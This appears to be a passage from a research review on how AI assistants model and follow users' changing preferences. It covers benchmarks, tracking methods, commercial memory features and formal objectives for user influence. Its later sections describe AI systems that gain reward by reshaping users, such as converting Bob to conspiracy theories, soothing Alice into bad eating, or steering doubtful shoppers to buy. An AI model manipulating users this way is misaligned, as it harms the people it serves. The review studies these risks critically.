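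The researchers had fifteen annotators check some of the material. The annotators took a personality test and considered questions that matched their own dominant trait, and they approved of the intended reply 91% of the time. This shows that the replies appealed to people with the trait. The evidence for the theory would be stronger if people with the opposite trait had rejected the same replies.

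### Simulated users and real people

Simulated users have latent preferences because someone wrote them in. A high score on these tests shows that a model can find a definite preference when one exists, but not that real people have such preferences.

A language model wrote the context-dependent preferences in Gao and colleagues' data, so how often a topic appears mainly reflects how that model portrays people. Gao and colleagues report that relationships are the most common topic, and they nevertheless take this as a sign that the data captures how much people vary in social life.

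The same problem affects the life events in *HorizonBench*. To check that the questions were fair, the researchers showed annotators a user's old preference and her messages about the event, and asked which of five preferences she now had. The majority of three annotators picked the intended one for 86.7% of 60 questions. This shows that readers largely agree about what the event implies, but not that real people change in that way. Most readers might expect a new chief executive to lose patience with Socratic discussion and want direct advice, but many chief executives may still enjoy it. A model could score well by learning the annotators' stereotypes and then misjudge users who kept their old preferences after such an event.

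The researchers surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks to decide how often preferences should change. In each survey, participants described an experience they expected to have in the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect. They rated the same preferences again in the next survey. After 17.5% of the 470 events in the main analysis, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

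Reported preferences can therefore shift a lot in two weeks, but the figure doesn't show that the events caused the shifts. People rarely repeat their ratings exactly. If every rating independently had a 13% chance of moving three points for unrelated reasons, about 17.5% of events would meet the threshold for a large change even if events had no effect. The survey also recorded changes around events that participants delayed or cancelled, which would help to measure this noise, but the researchers excluded them from the estimate. The result also depends on the threshold, since the share is 45.7% at two points and 6.6% at four. About 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, so they may not represent other users.

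Low scores on simulated users don't necessarily carry over to real users better than high scores do, because a benchmark can be harder than ordinary use, as when researchers keep only the questions that five models got wrong. A model that can't find a preference planted on purpose will probably struggle with one that a real person barely reveals, but comparing data from simulated and real users directly is more informative.

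*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* compares real chatbot conversations from 47 users with synthetic conversations from 30, drawn equally from CUPID, PrefEval and a third benchmark. A language model extracted attributes (lasting facts and preferences) from each history, and three annotators checked whether the conversations supported them. The annotators judged an additional 22% of the attributes from real conversations problematic.

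The researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 1,225 cases that annotators had marked as uncertain. The most common fault, at 53.9%, was overgeneralisation, such as concluding that a user is learning French from one request for a translation. In another 20.3%, the visible conversation contained no evidence for the attribute. In 16.1%, details of the task were mistaken for facts about the user, such as five years of marketing experience taken from a fictional cover letter.

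Most tests with simulated users do little to discourage models from recording preferences that users don't have, because every history contains a preference to find. The programmer's choice between verb tables was a non-attitude, meaning it reflected no real preference, so a model should leave it out of the profile. A benchmark made only of definite preferences can't test whether a model does this.

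After the extraction stage, when models judged which attributes should affect the answer to a new prompt, they selected 20 to 40% more than people did. When models wrote personalised answers using relevant attributes, people judged the results no better than generic answers in 54.6% of cases. Language models acting as judges scored the personalised answers too highly. This is a particular concern for S2Pref and for the part of CUPID that scores written answers, because both use a language model as the judge.

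These results suggest that tests on simulated users often overstate how well a model would personalise answers for real ones, but no single correction converts one score into the other. The annotators agreed only modestly about the extracted attributes (0.31 after correction for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also judged whether the text supported an attribute, not whether the user had it. Real and synthetic conversations also differ in ways other than whether the user is real, since CUPID's dialogues were checked to make sure each relevant preference was visible.

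In a small test on 250 extracted attributes, the researchers used a classifier to flag unsupported ones and sent them back for revision, which raised the share that people accepted from 58% to more than 90%. However, an accepted attribute isn't necessarily useful. Changing "is learning French" to "once asked for a French translation" makes a profile entry true, but the assistant can do little with it.

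*ProcessPrefBench* (2026) draws its preferences from corrections that two knowledge workers gave an AI product in real conversations. It contains 66 cases in which a preference revealed in one task should apply to another. Across three models, answers followed the person's preferences better when the model had access to the relevant conversation. Because these preferences were not written for a simulation, the result is some evidence that real people have working habits that carry over between tasks. The models also made a version of the over-inference error, stating details from the old task as unsupported claims in the new one.

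Two people are too few to show how common such habits are. One annotator also helped create the benchmark and held some of the preferences. The benchmark gives the model the relevant conversation, so it doesn't test whether a model could find that conversation in a long history.

A stronger test would survey real people about their preferences before and after their lives change. A model given their conversations from the period in between would have to predict the later answers more accurately than assuming that nothing has changed. The 160-person survey already includes repeated ratings and people's own forecasts of them, but no conversations with an assistant.

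## How personalised systems can follow a changing user

A system can misjudge a user's preferences because its evidence is old, because the evidence came from a different task, or because she hasn't yet formed the preference it is trying to infer. These causes need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

### Giving old choices less weight

The simplest remedy for drift is to keep the usual training method but count recent choices more heavily. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, applied this to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method minimises

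$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log P_i$$

where $P_i$ is the predicted probability of the choice that someone made at time $t_i$, $T$ is the present, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that sets how fast old choices lose weight. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a choice loses half its weight about every 14 time steps. If every step brings the same number of choices, even an endless history counts for no more than 20 steps of fresh ones.

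The method was tested on simulated drift. In one test, the preferred answers to questions about world affairs shifted over 100 steps from American opinion to that of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted method predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored dates. In other tests, where most preferences reversed shortly before the end, the gap reached 20 points. Discounting did no measurable harm when preferences had not changed.

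The method requires dated choices and a good estimate of how fast preferences change. Its theoretical guarantee assumes a known limit on the total drift, and in one set of experiments the researchers calculated $\gamma$ from when they had made the preferences change, which a real system wouldn't know. The guarantee is also weaker than the usual one for fixed preferences, because halving the error bound takes 16 times as much data instead of four times as much.

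Discounting older choices also makes it harder to infer preferences that depend on context. After the programmer makes 30 coding choices in a row, one per step, her last Portuguese lesson counts for only about a fifth as much as her latest coding choice.

### Keeping several explanations at once

A system can also treat the user's current preference as a hidden state and revise its estimate after each choice. Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTrace*, do this in ordinary language. Their system keeps five written hypotheses about what the user wants in the current session, each with a weight. When the user picks one of several answers, a language model scores all the answers under each hypothesis, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into a probability for the choice she made. The weights then change according to

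$$w_t^{(k)} \propto w_{t-1}^{(k)}\;\hat{P}\big(a_t \mid x_t, C_t, h_t^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $h_t^{(k)}$ is hypothesis $k$, $w_t^{(k)}$ is its weight after turn $t$, and $a_t$ is the answer the user chose from the set $C_t$ in response to prompt $x_t$. The system multiplies each old weight by the probability of the choice under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the programmer has just started using an unfamiliar database. Offered a full explanation or a bare command, she first picks the explanation for the database, then the bare command for a tool she uses every day. The table shows invented probabilities for three hypotheses across both choices.

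| Hypothesis | Starting weight | Probability of first choice | New weight | Probability of second choice | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants short answers to all technical questions | 60% | 0.2 | 27% | 0.8 | 32% |
| She wants explanations only of unfamiliar things | 30% | 0.8 | 53% | 0.8 | 65% |
| She wants long answers to everything | 10% | 0.9 | 20% | 0.1 | 3% |

Both choices support the second hypothesis, which becomes more likely than the first, though the first remains possible. If the profile stored only her average preferred length, the two choices would seem to contradict each other.

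Between updates, the language model rewrites hypotheses to fit new evidence, merges those that are nearly identical, and fills the empty places with new ones. It also skips turns that reveal little about preferences, such as greetings, which made up 49% of the turns in PRISM. At the end of a session, the system moves each hypothesis's stored weight part of the way towards its weight in the session:

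$$p_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{old}} + \alpha w, \qquad \alpha = \big(1-e^{-n}\big)\sqrt{1-H}$$

where $n$ is the number of informative turns and $H$ measures how evenly the final weights are spread, from 0 when one hypothesis has all the weight to 1 when they are equal. After the programmer's two choices, $\alpha$ is about 0.49. If the second hypothesis had a stored weight of 30%, it would rise to about 47%.

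This "long-term" memory can change very quickly. Five informative choices that leave almost no doubt would give an $\alpha$ of about 0.99, so one such session would almost entirely replace the stored weights. The formula also gives the same result whether the previous session was yesterday or a year ago. The system labels each hypothesis with its topic, so a session on databases shouldn't much affect the programmer's other preferences, such as those for her lessons.

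Shen and colleagues tested the system on 50 PRISM users with more than 20 turns each. After the twentieth turn, it predicted 61.4% of choices correctly, while the best competing method, a running summary of the user, predicted 54.4%. On simulated users from another dataset, PersonaMem-v2, the figures were 37.7% and 30.4%. The PRISM users made only about 24 choices each, so the PRISM comparison covers at most about 200 choices, and the seven-point lead is at most about 14 choices.

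A cheaper version of HyperTrace that used several language models reached 58.8% on PRISM, and 55.7% when the researchers withheld four fifths of the choices. The running summary fell to 45.8% under the same restriction. HyperTrace therefore doesn't need feedback on every turn, but it does need users to choose explicitly between answers. Most assistant users see one answer at a time, and HyperTrace can't yet learn from a complaint or from a user who silently gives up.

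### Using evidence from similar situations

When preferences depend on context, systems usually retrieve only stored entries from situations like the current one. HyperTrace does this at the start of a session by retrieving the five stored hypotheses whose topics and wording best match the user's first message. Removing the topic labels lowered its accuracy on PRISM from 61.4% to 55.7%, and its answers were no longer more similar to the answers the user chose than to those the user rejected.

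A topic is only a rough guide to where a preference applies. Shen and colleagues describe a PRISM user who showed a liking for self-care in a conversation about relationships. When the same user was later struggling to make art, the system used this preference to suggest short, low-pressure exercises. Strict matching by topic would have missed the connection. Topic labels also don't separate the programmer's questions during an outage from those on a quiet Sunday, because both are about databases.

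Some researchers therefore model the user's cognitive state, meaning everything that affects her evaluation at the moment. *Cognitive World Model for Progressive BDI/E Trajectory Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2026) tracks four parts of it through a conversation: what the user believes, rightly or wrongly; what she wants, prefers or avoids; what she intends to do; and how she feels. When the programmer asks for a shorter answer, a liking for brevity is then only one possible explanation.

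*Mind Modeling* gives the example of a robot that helps an elderly woman take medication. She doesn't mention it at the usual time and seems to hesitate. The robot considers whether she believes she has already taken it, has forgotten it, or is avoiding the subject, then gently asks her. A conventional profile might instead record poor adherence. Her answer changes the weight of each explanation, and none of them requires adding a preference to her profile. *Mind Modeling* offers no experiment, and it warns that such a system may attribute beliefs or emotions to people too confidently.

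Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, did test a system of this kind, called PUMA. It models how the user's state $s$ changes in response to the system's previous action $a$, and how that state leads to what she says next, $o$:

$$p(o_t, s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\;p(o_t \mid s_t)$$

The first factor predicts her next state, and the second predicts her words. Before replying, PUMA estimates the consequences of several possible actions and picks the one with the lowest score on

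$$G(a) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(s_{t+1})\big]}_{\text{remaining uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_{\text{pref}}(o_{t+1})\big]}_{\text{distance from the system's goal}}$$

where $H(s_{t+1})$ is the uncertainty left about her state once she has replied, and $p_{\text{pref}}$ is high for replies that the system aims to bring about. An action scores well if it reveals the user's state, moves her towards the goal, or does some of both.

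The researchers used PUMA for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. The hidden state was the client's readiness to change, which had three stages, from not considering change to preparing for it. With one of two small language models, 75.9% of simulated clients reached the last stage, compared with 52% for the best competing system. Without predictions of future states in PUMA's planning, the share was 62.1%.

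These percentages match a test on 29 clients, so the predictions of future states helped about four of them. PUMA was also only slightly better than a long prompt at identifying a client's current stage, at 68.9% against 66.7% of the 427 turns tested, a difference of about nine turns. Another language model simulated the clients, and real ones might respond differently. A language model also judged the quality of the counselling and rated PUMA above human counsellors. That rating should be treated with caution because such judges scored personalised answers generously in the tests described earlier.

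### Whether the hidden profile has gone

These systems let preferences change, but they all still assume a latent preference and some kind of stability. HyperTrace assumes that each session has one preference state, which exists before the user chooses and explains her choices until the topic changes. PUMA allows a new state at every turn, but assumes that fixed rules govern how people in each state respond and what moves them to the next.

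A system can assume that a user's preferences are stable within a conversation without assuming that they are stable for longer. This weaker assumption is often more plausible, since a person's mood may last through a conversation even if it doesn't last the week. But a system that tracks that mood has only the evidence from that conversation, which may be two or three choices.

Faster tracking doesn't help with non-attitudes, because there is no preference to track. HyperTrace's weights add up to 1, so they show which hypothesis fits best but not whether any of them fits well. If the programmer keeps choosing whichever version appears first on the screen, and that is usually the one with the verb table, the hypothesis that she likes to see tables first will gain weight. A developer could catch some of these cases by swapping the order of the versions and checking whether the leading hypothesis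 predicts her next choices better than a coin toss.

### Preferences that users haven't formed

Most assistants respond to a vague request by asking questions. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that this treats every user as an expert who could describe exactly what she wants if asked. Someone buying her first hiking boots may not know that tread depth determines where she can walk safely, so she couldn't give a useful answer if the assistant asked what depth she prefers.

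Saracay and colleagues propose COPREF, a model of users who form preferences while interacting with an assistant. A user starts with preferences about only a few of a product's features and can judge recommendations only by those. She forms preferences about the other features when the assistant gives her what she needs to do so. The model bases this process on a classification from economics.

| Kind of feature | What the user needs | Example |
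|---|---|---|
| Search | A question, because she already knows what she wants | Price |
| Experience | Real options to look at or compare | The cut of a sweater |
| Credence | An explanation, because she lacks technical knowledge | Viscose or lyocell fabric |

To test the idea on people, the researchers asked 25 participants about ten features of a sweater. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. However, any written answer counted as a preference, so some may have been non-attitudes. The study doesn't show whether participants would have given the same answers a week later or been happier with the sweater.

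The researchers then built COSHOP, a shopping test with 300 simulated users. Each is based on a real customer and has a hidden target, usually the last product the customer bought or rated highly. In the fashion part, a user starts with preferences about an average of four of the roughly 37 features that apply to the target. The assistant has five turns of conversation, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. It succeeds only if the user picks the target, so the user has to know enough to recognise it.

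Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right product 94.3% of the time when given all the user's preferences in advance, but only 27.6% of the time after a conversation. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when questions alone could reveal every preference and 27.7% when some features required examples or explanations. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% in any part of the test, though newer models have since overtaken them all.

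The models asked many questions and showed examples, but typically gave no explanations. In one in five of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked the user to confirm something she had already said. When complete product descriptions replaced the models' own, GPT-4.1 mini's average success rose from 36% to 46%. A real shopper may absorb a list of dozens of attributes less reliably than a simulated one.

Saracay and colleagues gave two models a record of the user's past ratings in all three parts of the test, and the models' success rate was lower with the record than without it in all six comparisons. Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but a long purchase history is still a poor substitute for telling users what they don't know about their next purchase.

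The test probably exaggerates how much users need to learn. The researchers sorted features by how often each customer had bought products with them, relative to the catalogue, and treated rare or neglected features as credence features. As a result, simulated readers can't name a favourite author until the assistant explains something about authors, and simulated shoppers can't say whether they want a waterproof coat until they have seen one.

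### Help that steers

Each simulated user in COPREF has a target product from the start, and examples or explanations only reveal the preferences that the target implies, so users don't really construct their preferences. This is closer to Simonson's inherent preferences, which people discover when they encounter the right object, than to the answers Slovic describes, which people work out when asked. It also means that the assistant can't push a user towards the wrong preference, because she ends up wanting what the target has whatever examples she sees.

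With real people, the choice of examples could affect the result. Suppose the programmer asks for a Portuguese course and the assistant shows her three that are mostly conversation. She decides that speaking practice matters most and compares the courses on that basis. Three courses built around reading might have led her to care about literature. Either way, she could explain her choice, and her history would contain a clear preference for later systems to use.

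The assistant can't avoid this influence by saying less, because if it shows her nothing, she may choose by price, the only feature she understands. It can reduce the influence by showing examples that differ widely and explaining the trade-offs of each. Developers could measure the remaining influence by adapting the test suggested earlier for unfamiliar objects to show different users different examples instead of different descriptions.

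PUMA makes the influence explicit. $p_{\text{pref}}$ represents the outcomes that the system prefers, and the model of the user predicts which action will bring them about. A better model of how users change therefore helps the system change them as well as follow them. A client who wants to stop smoking may welcome this influence. But a shop could use the same formula with a purchase as the goal, and the system would then treat a customer's doubts as a state to move her out of.

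### What ChatGPT and Claude remember

Commercial assistants use simpler methods than these, judging by their makers' descriptions. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the current system continually updates a broad summary of relevant context, drawing on past chats and, for some users, on files and connected apps such as Gmail. An older system keeps a list of separate memories, and some users can switch between the two. In an example from OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a user once said that she likes Thai food, and ChatGPT may take this into account when she later asks what to have for lunch.

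Anthropic's older memory system for Claude rewrote a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude now saves short files on individual topics during the conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, Claude has the new date when the next conversation starts.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
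|---|---|---|
| Main form of memory | A continually updated summary | Short files, one per topic |
| What users can inspect | The summary, and sources listed under some answers | Every saved topic |
| How users can correct it | Tell ChatGPT, or edit the summary | Tell Claude, or edit the file |
| Effect of deleting a chat | A separate saved memory may remain | Memories from the chat remain |
| Health, religion and similar topics | Memory may include them if the user shares them | Not saved unless the user turns this on |

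How well users can correct a profile depends partly on how much of it they can inspect, which differs between ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI states that ChatGPT's summary may omit details that ChatGPT can use, and that the listed sources may not include everything that shaped an answer. A user can therefore correct every line of the summary and still get answers based on other information. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes the list of topics as complete, but Claude can also search old chats through a separate feature with its own switch.

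Removing an entry can take several steps. In ChatGPT, the option "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a fact without deleting its source. To remove a saved memory fully, the user has to delete the memory itself, the chat in which she first shared it, and any other copies, such as those in files or connected apps. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. Even a system that follows a request to forget something can keep related information. In Shen and colleagues' tests, a simulated user asked HyperTrace not to remember that he read classic African literature. It recorded the restriction but kept an inference from the same turn that he liked discussing postcolonial books.

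Neither company describes a way to give an entry an expiry date. Claude's memory deletes an entry because of its age only if the organisation has set a retention period and nothing has updated the entry within that period. This rule could delete a stable preference that never needed updating and keep an outdated one because the user still mentions the topic.

Both assistants let users divide their work into projects, which is a simple remedy for context-dependent preferences. The programmer could keep her coding and her Portuguese in separate projects in Claude, each with its own memory. By default, though, Claude also uses her general memory in both projects, and it can use what it learns in a project in chats outside it. To keep her taste for terse code out of her lessons completely, she would have to turn off a setting in the project.

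Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's figures, in which ChatGPT's adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, and its long-term accuracy from 52.2% to 75.1%. These are large gains, but they come from the company's own tests. Anthropic's example of a moved deadline is an easy case because the user states the change. In the simulated tests described earlier, models did much worse when they had to infer an unstated change.

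### Letting users state what they want

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, argue that even an editable profile is the wrong kind of record, because it describes who the user is but doesn't let her say how she wants to be served now. They propose a "user-controlled intent layer" that would hold temporary goals, exclusions and limits on what an assistant may do, as well as lasting preferences. A user might ask for nothing emotionally intense this week, or for a quiet hotel near a venue instead of a photogenic one. The assistant would pass these instructions to the shops and services it deals with.

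Such a record would need details about each entry as well as its text. Liu and colleagues suggest storing the entry's scope, how long it applies, how certain it is and where it came from. The programmer's record might look like this.

| Entry | Applies to | Source | Lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give short answers | Code | Inferred from 70 choices | Several choices contradict it |
| Give hints before solutions | Portuguese lessons | She said so in March | Her exam in June |
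| Don't suggest paid courses | Everything | She said so today | The end of the month |

The second column keeps the system from applying a coding preference to lessons, the third separates the user's instructions from the system's inferences, and the last keeps the system from treating a temporary wish as permanent.

The proposal comes from a position paper without an experiment, so nobody yet knows whether people would maintain such a record. It also assumes that users know what they want, which Saracay and colleagues dispute for unfamiliar subjects. Users' stated wishes can also conflict with their behaviour, as when a learner who has asked for hints keeps demanding solutions. Liu and colleagues treat the choice between following wishes and following behaviour as an ethical question that better software won't resolve.

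### When to ask again

An assistant that is unsure of a preference can rely on the profile or ask. Let $p$ be the probability that the profile is right, $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong preference, $q$ the trouble of answering a question, and $a$ the probability that the user's answer is right. Relying on the profile has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$, and asking costs $q + (1-a)L$. Asking is therefore better when

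$$(a-p)\,L > q$$

Suppose that users always know the answer, so that $a = 1$, and that 3% of the preferences in a profile stop being true each month. The table uses invented losses to show how long an initially correct entry remains good enough to use without asking, if a question takes the user five seconds.

| Use of the entry | Loss if it is wrong | Ask when $p$ falls below | Time until then |
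|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a coding answer | 20 seconds | 75% | About 9 months |
| Level of one Portuguese exercise | 10 minutes | 99.2% | About 8 days |
| Level of a whole course | 10 hours | 99.99% | A few hours |

The preferences in every row change at the same rate, and only the stakes differ. With a single expiry date for the whole profile, the system would either bother the programmer about trivial things or let an old guess determine her course. For the same reason, a system can reasonably use one remark about Thai food to suggest lunch, but not to book a month of meals.

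The calculation changes when the user may not know the answer. If the programmer has never taken a course, asking whether she prefers a grammatical or a conversational method may give the right answer only half the time. If the profile is also right half the time, $a - p$ is zero and asking gains nothing, however much is at stake. If trying a lesson of each kind takes an hour in total and raises $a$ to 80%, then with ten hours at risk the trial saves her three hours on average, before subtracting the hour spent on it.

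## What changing preferences do to the goal of alignment

Even a system that tracked its user's preferences perfectly would need a rule for which ones to serve when they conflict over time. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Both requests are clear, so better evidence about what she wanted on either day wouldn't show which one the assistant should follow.

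In a second version of the story, developers train the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly content, though this would have horrified her at the start. Kanwal and Tran argue that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, it can't distinguish a system that respects its users from one that wins their approval by shaping what they want. Weeks of chatbot use changed some preferences in the randomised trials described earlier, so the danger isn't purely hypothetical.

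### A decision process in which the user can change

The standard model of a system that acts over time is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in state $s$, the system takes an action $a$, the world moves to a new state $s'$, and a fixed reward function $R(s,a,s')$ scores the step. Developers look for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward.

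Carroll and colleagues add the user's cognitive state $\theta$, which covers her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and an action can change both the world and the user. The probability of each outcome is

$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

This model is called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Alice's assistant changes $s$ when it orders a burger, and $\theta$ when it tells her not to worry about her cholesterol. The model also lets one version of a person evaluate what happens to another, so Alice at the start can judge what the assistant should do later, when she no longer cares about her health.

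Designers could instead treat $\theta$ as part of the state in an ordinary decision process, but they would still have to choose which version of Alice scores each step. Carroll and colleagues prove that designers can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary one once they have made this choice, so the mathematics doesn't determine which version they should choose. Better data wouldn't either, because the model already assumes that designers know every version's reward function and how each action would change the user.

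People also change without AI, so defining AI influence requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use what would have happened if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence the user if every optimal policy under it makes her cognitive state develop differently from that baseline. This definition includes side effects, so a system can have such an incentive even if nobody trained it to change people. The baseline is hard to apply to a video site because the site has to show its users something.

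### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either do nothing or show Bob conspiracy theories. If it shows them, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his original state. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions as follows.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
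| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob's current evaluation scores each step, and the system adds up the scores over a horizon of $H$ steps. Doing nothing throughout earns $10H$. Showing conspiracy theories throughout earns $-100$ on the first step and 100 on each later one, for a total of $100H - 200$.

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
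| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

If the interaction lasts three steps or more, the best policy under this objective is to turn Bob into someone he never wanted to be. Changing him scores 110 points less than doing nothing in the first step and 90 points more in each later step. Carroll and colleagues point out that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning use roughly this objective, because each click or view reflects what the user wants at that moment.

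Even if original Bob hated the idea enough to score it much lower than −100, as a defender of this objective could argue, the penalty would have to exceed 8,900 to prevent influence over 100 steps, and it would have to keep growing with the horizon. The conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in response, and the two would never settle on final numbers.

Adding up scores from different versions of a person also assumes that they all use the same scale. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a user's original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while her changed self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points. Yet over three steps, inaction scores 15 in total, while influencing her twice and then stopping scores 45. The system influences her against the preference of both selves because her changed self gives higher scores to everything. Something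 similar could happen with star ratings if a site made its users rate more generously.

Scoring every step by the user's initial evaluation protects original Bob, because the system then does nothing. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest, it would try to draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the system later may not help, because Bob would repeat the preference that the system had kept in place.

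Evaluating outcomes by the user's initial preferences can even lead the system to change the user. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant following this wish motivates him to become one. He then finds that he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still judges outcomes by his original preferences.

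Both objectives can result from assuming that preferences are static. A developer who thinks of a user as having one reward function may not notice that training data from different times reflects different preferences, or that in December the system will still follow the preferences the user gave in a January questionnaire.

### When versions of a person disagree

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every version of the person that could arise. Bob's case is ambiguous because his original self wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, while his later self wants it to always show them.

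Preference drift doesn't always create this problem. The programmer wants long explanations when she starts learning Portuguese and short ones a year later, but as a beginner she would probably agree that the explanations should get shorter as she improves. Both versions of her can endorse a policy of adapting to her level, so an assistant that tracks her well can serve her without deciding which version has more authority.

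When versions of a person conflict, their scores may not contain enough information to resolve the conflict. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. When tired, Diana hates being nudged. Once energised, she wants the nudges, even at times when she is tired and won't want them. Her scores and the effects of the system's actions are identical to those in Bob's example, which involves conspiracy theories instead of nudges.

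Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob. If they are right, no formula that uses only these scores and transitions can give the correct answer in both cases. Designers could add to the model that exercise is healthy and that conspiracy theories are usually false, but they would then have to decide how much weight to give health and truth relative to what a person currently wants.

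### Short and long horizons

The calculation for Bob suggests limiting systems to short horizons. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result that seems to support this. It covers users with two possible cognitive states, when the effects of actions are certain and the change can't be reversed. Let $\bar r_0$ be the best average score per step that a system can earn without changing the user, and $\bar r_1$ an average that it can earn after changing her, with each step scored by the user at that time. If $\bar r_1 > \bar r_0$, influencing her becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. Any loss $C$ along the way is limited, while the gain keeps growing, so influence pays roughly when

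$$(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)\,H > C$$

The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he can change back, but the same reasoning applies to him. The theorem also doesn't predict harm, since a good language teacher may meet its condition if a student who understands more enjoys later lessons more.

A short horizon removes only influence that is rewarded later. A misleading headline gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon could also let a system learn to make people addicted, which no single recommendation could do. They also construct an artificial example in which influence is optimal exactly when the horizon is an odd number of steps.

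It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube's system chose videos one at a time, but based each choice on how much watching it would lead to over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company repeatedly deploys such a system and retrains it on the results, the system converges on the policy that maximises the long-term measure, provided that its predictions are accurate enough. Real predictions are imperfect and users' circumstances change, so in practice the system only tends towards that policy.

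### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including two of their own. The table's last column assumes that Bob starts in his original state and that the horizon is at least three steps, except for myopic reward, which always has a one-step horizon.

| Objective | What determines the score | Main failure | Converts Bob? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's evaluation at each step | Rewards changing her into someone who gives higher scores | Yes |
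| Final reward | Her evaluation at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections | Yes |
| Initial reward | Her evaluation at the start | Can lock her in or leave her unhappy later | No |
| Natural shifts reward | The evaluations she would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping her develop further, and still pushes Derek into poetry | No |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her evaluation at each step, allowing only policies that leave her natural development unchanged | Often allows little except inaction | No |
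| Myopic reward | Her current evaluation of the next step only | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable | No |
| Privileged reward | One evaluation that designers consider correct | Requires designers to choose it, and can still cause unwanted influence | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | All her possible evaluations, each of which can veto a policy | Often allows only inaction | No |

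Final reward is worse for Bob than real-time reward because it makes influencing him optimal even with a horizon of one step. When the system shows him a conspiracy theory, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and then scores what just happened at 100, compared with 10 if the system had done nothing.

Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles this objective if each word counts as a step, since people judge an answer after its words have affected them. If each whole answer counts as a step, the training looks more like myopic reward. Neither comparison is exact, because the people judging the answers are often not the people the assistant will later serve.

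ParetoUD takes its name from Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. A policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable if every possible version of the user expects it to be at least as good as the system doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{nothing}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total score according to version $\theta$. ParetoUD then excludes any policy that the system could improve for one version without making it worse for any other.

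This objective permits some influence. Carroll and colleagues imagine Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher each prefer their own career, but all versions of Taylor agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The objective therefore allows the system to encourage either career but doesn't determine which.

Showing Bob a conspiracy theory even once lowers his original self's total by 110, so doing nothing is the only policy that passes. The same is likely to happen whenever an assistant could affect many parts of someone's life, because each additional version of the user could veto a policy. Doing nothing may also be a poor safeguard. If Alice's assistant neither refuses nor orders the burger, she can order it herself, and the assistant has ignored both of her instructions.

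### What happened when researchers trained models on user feedback

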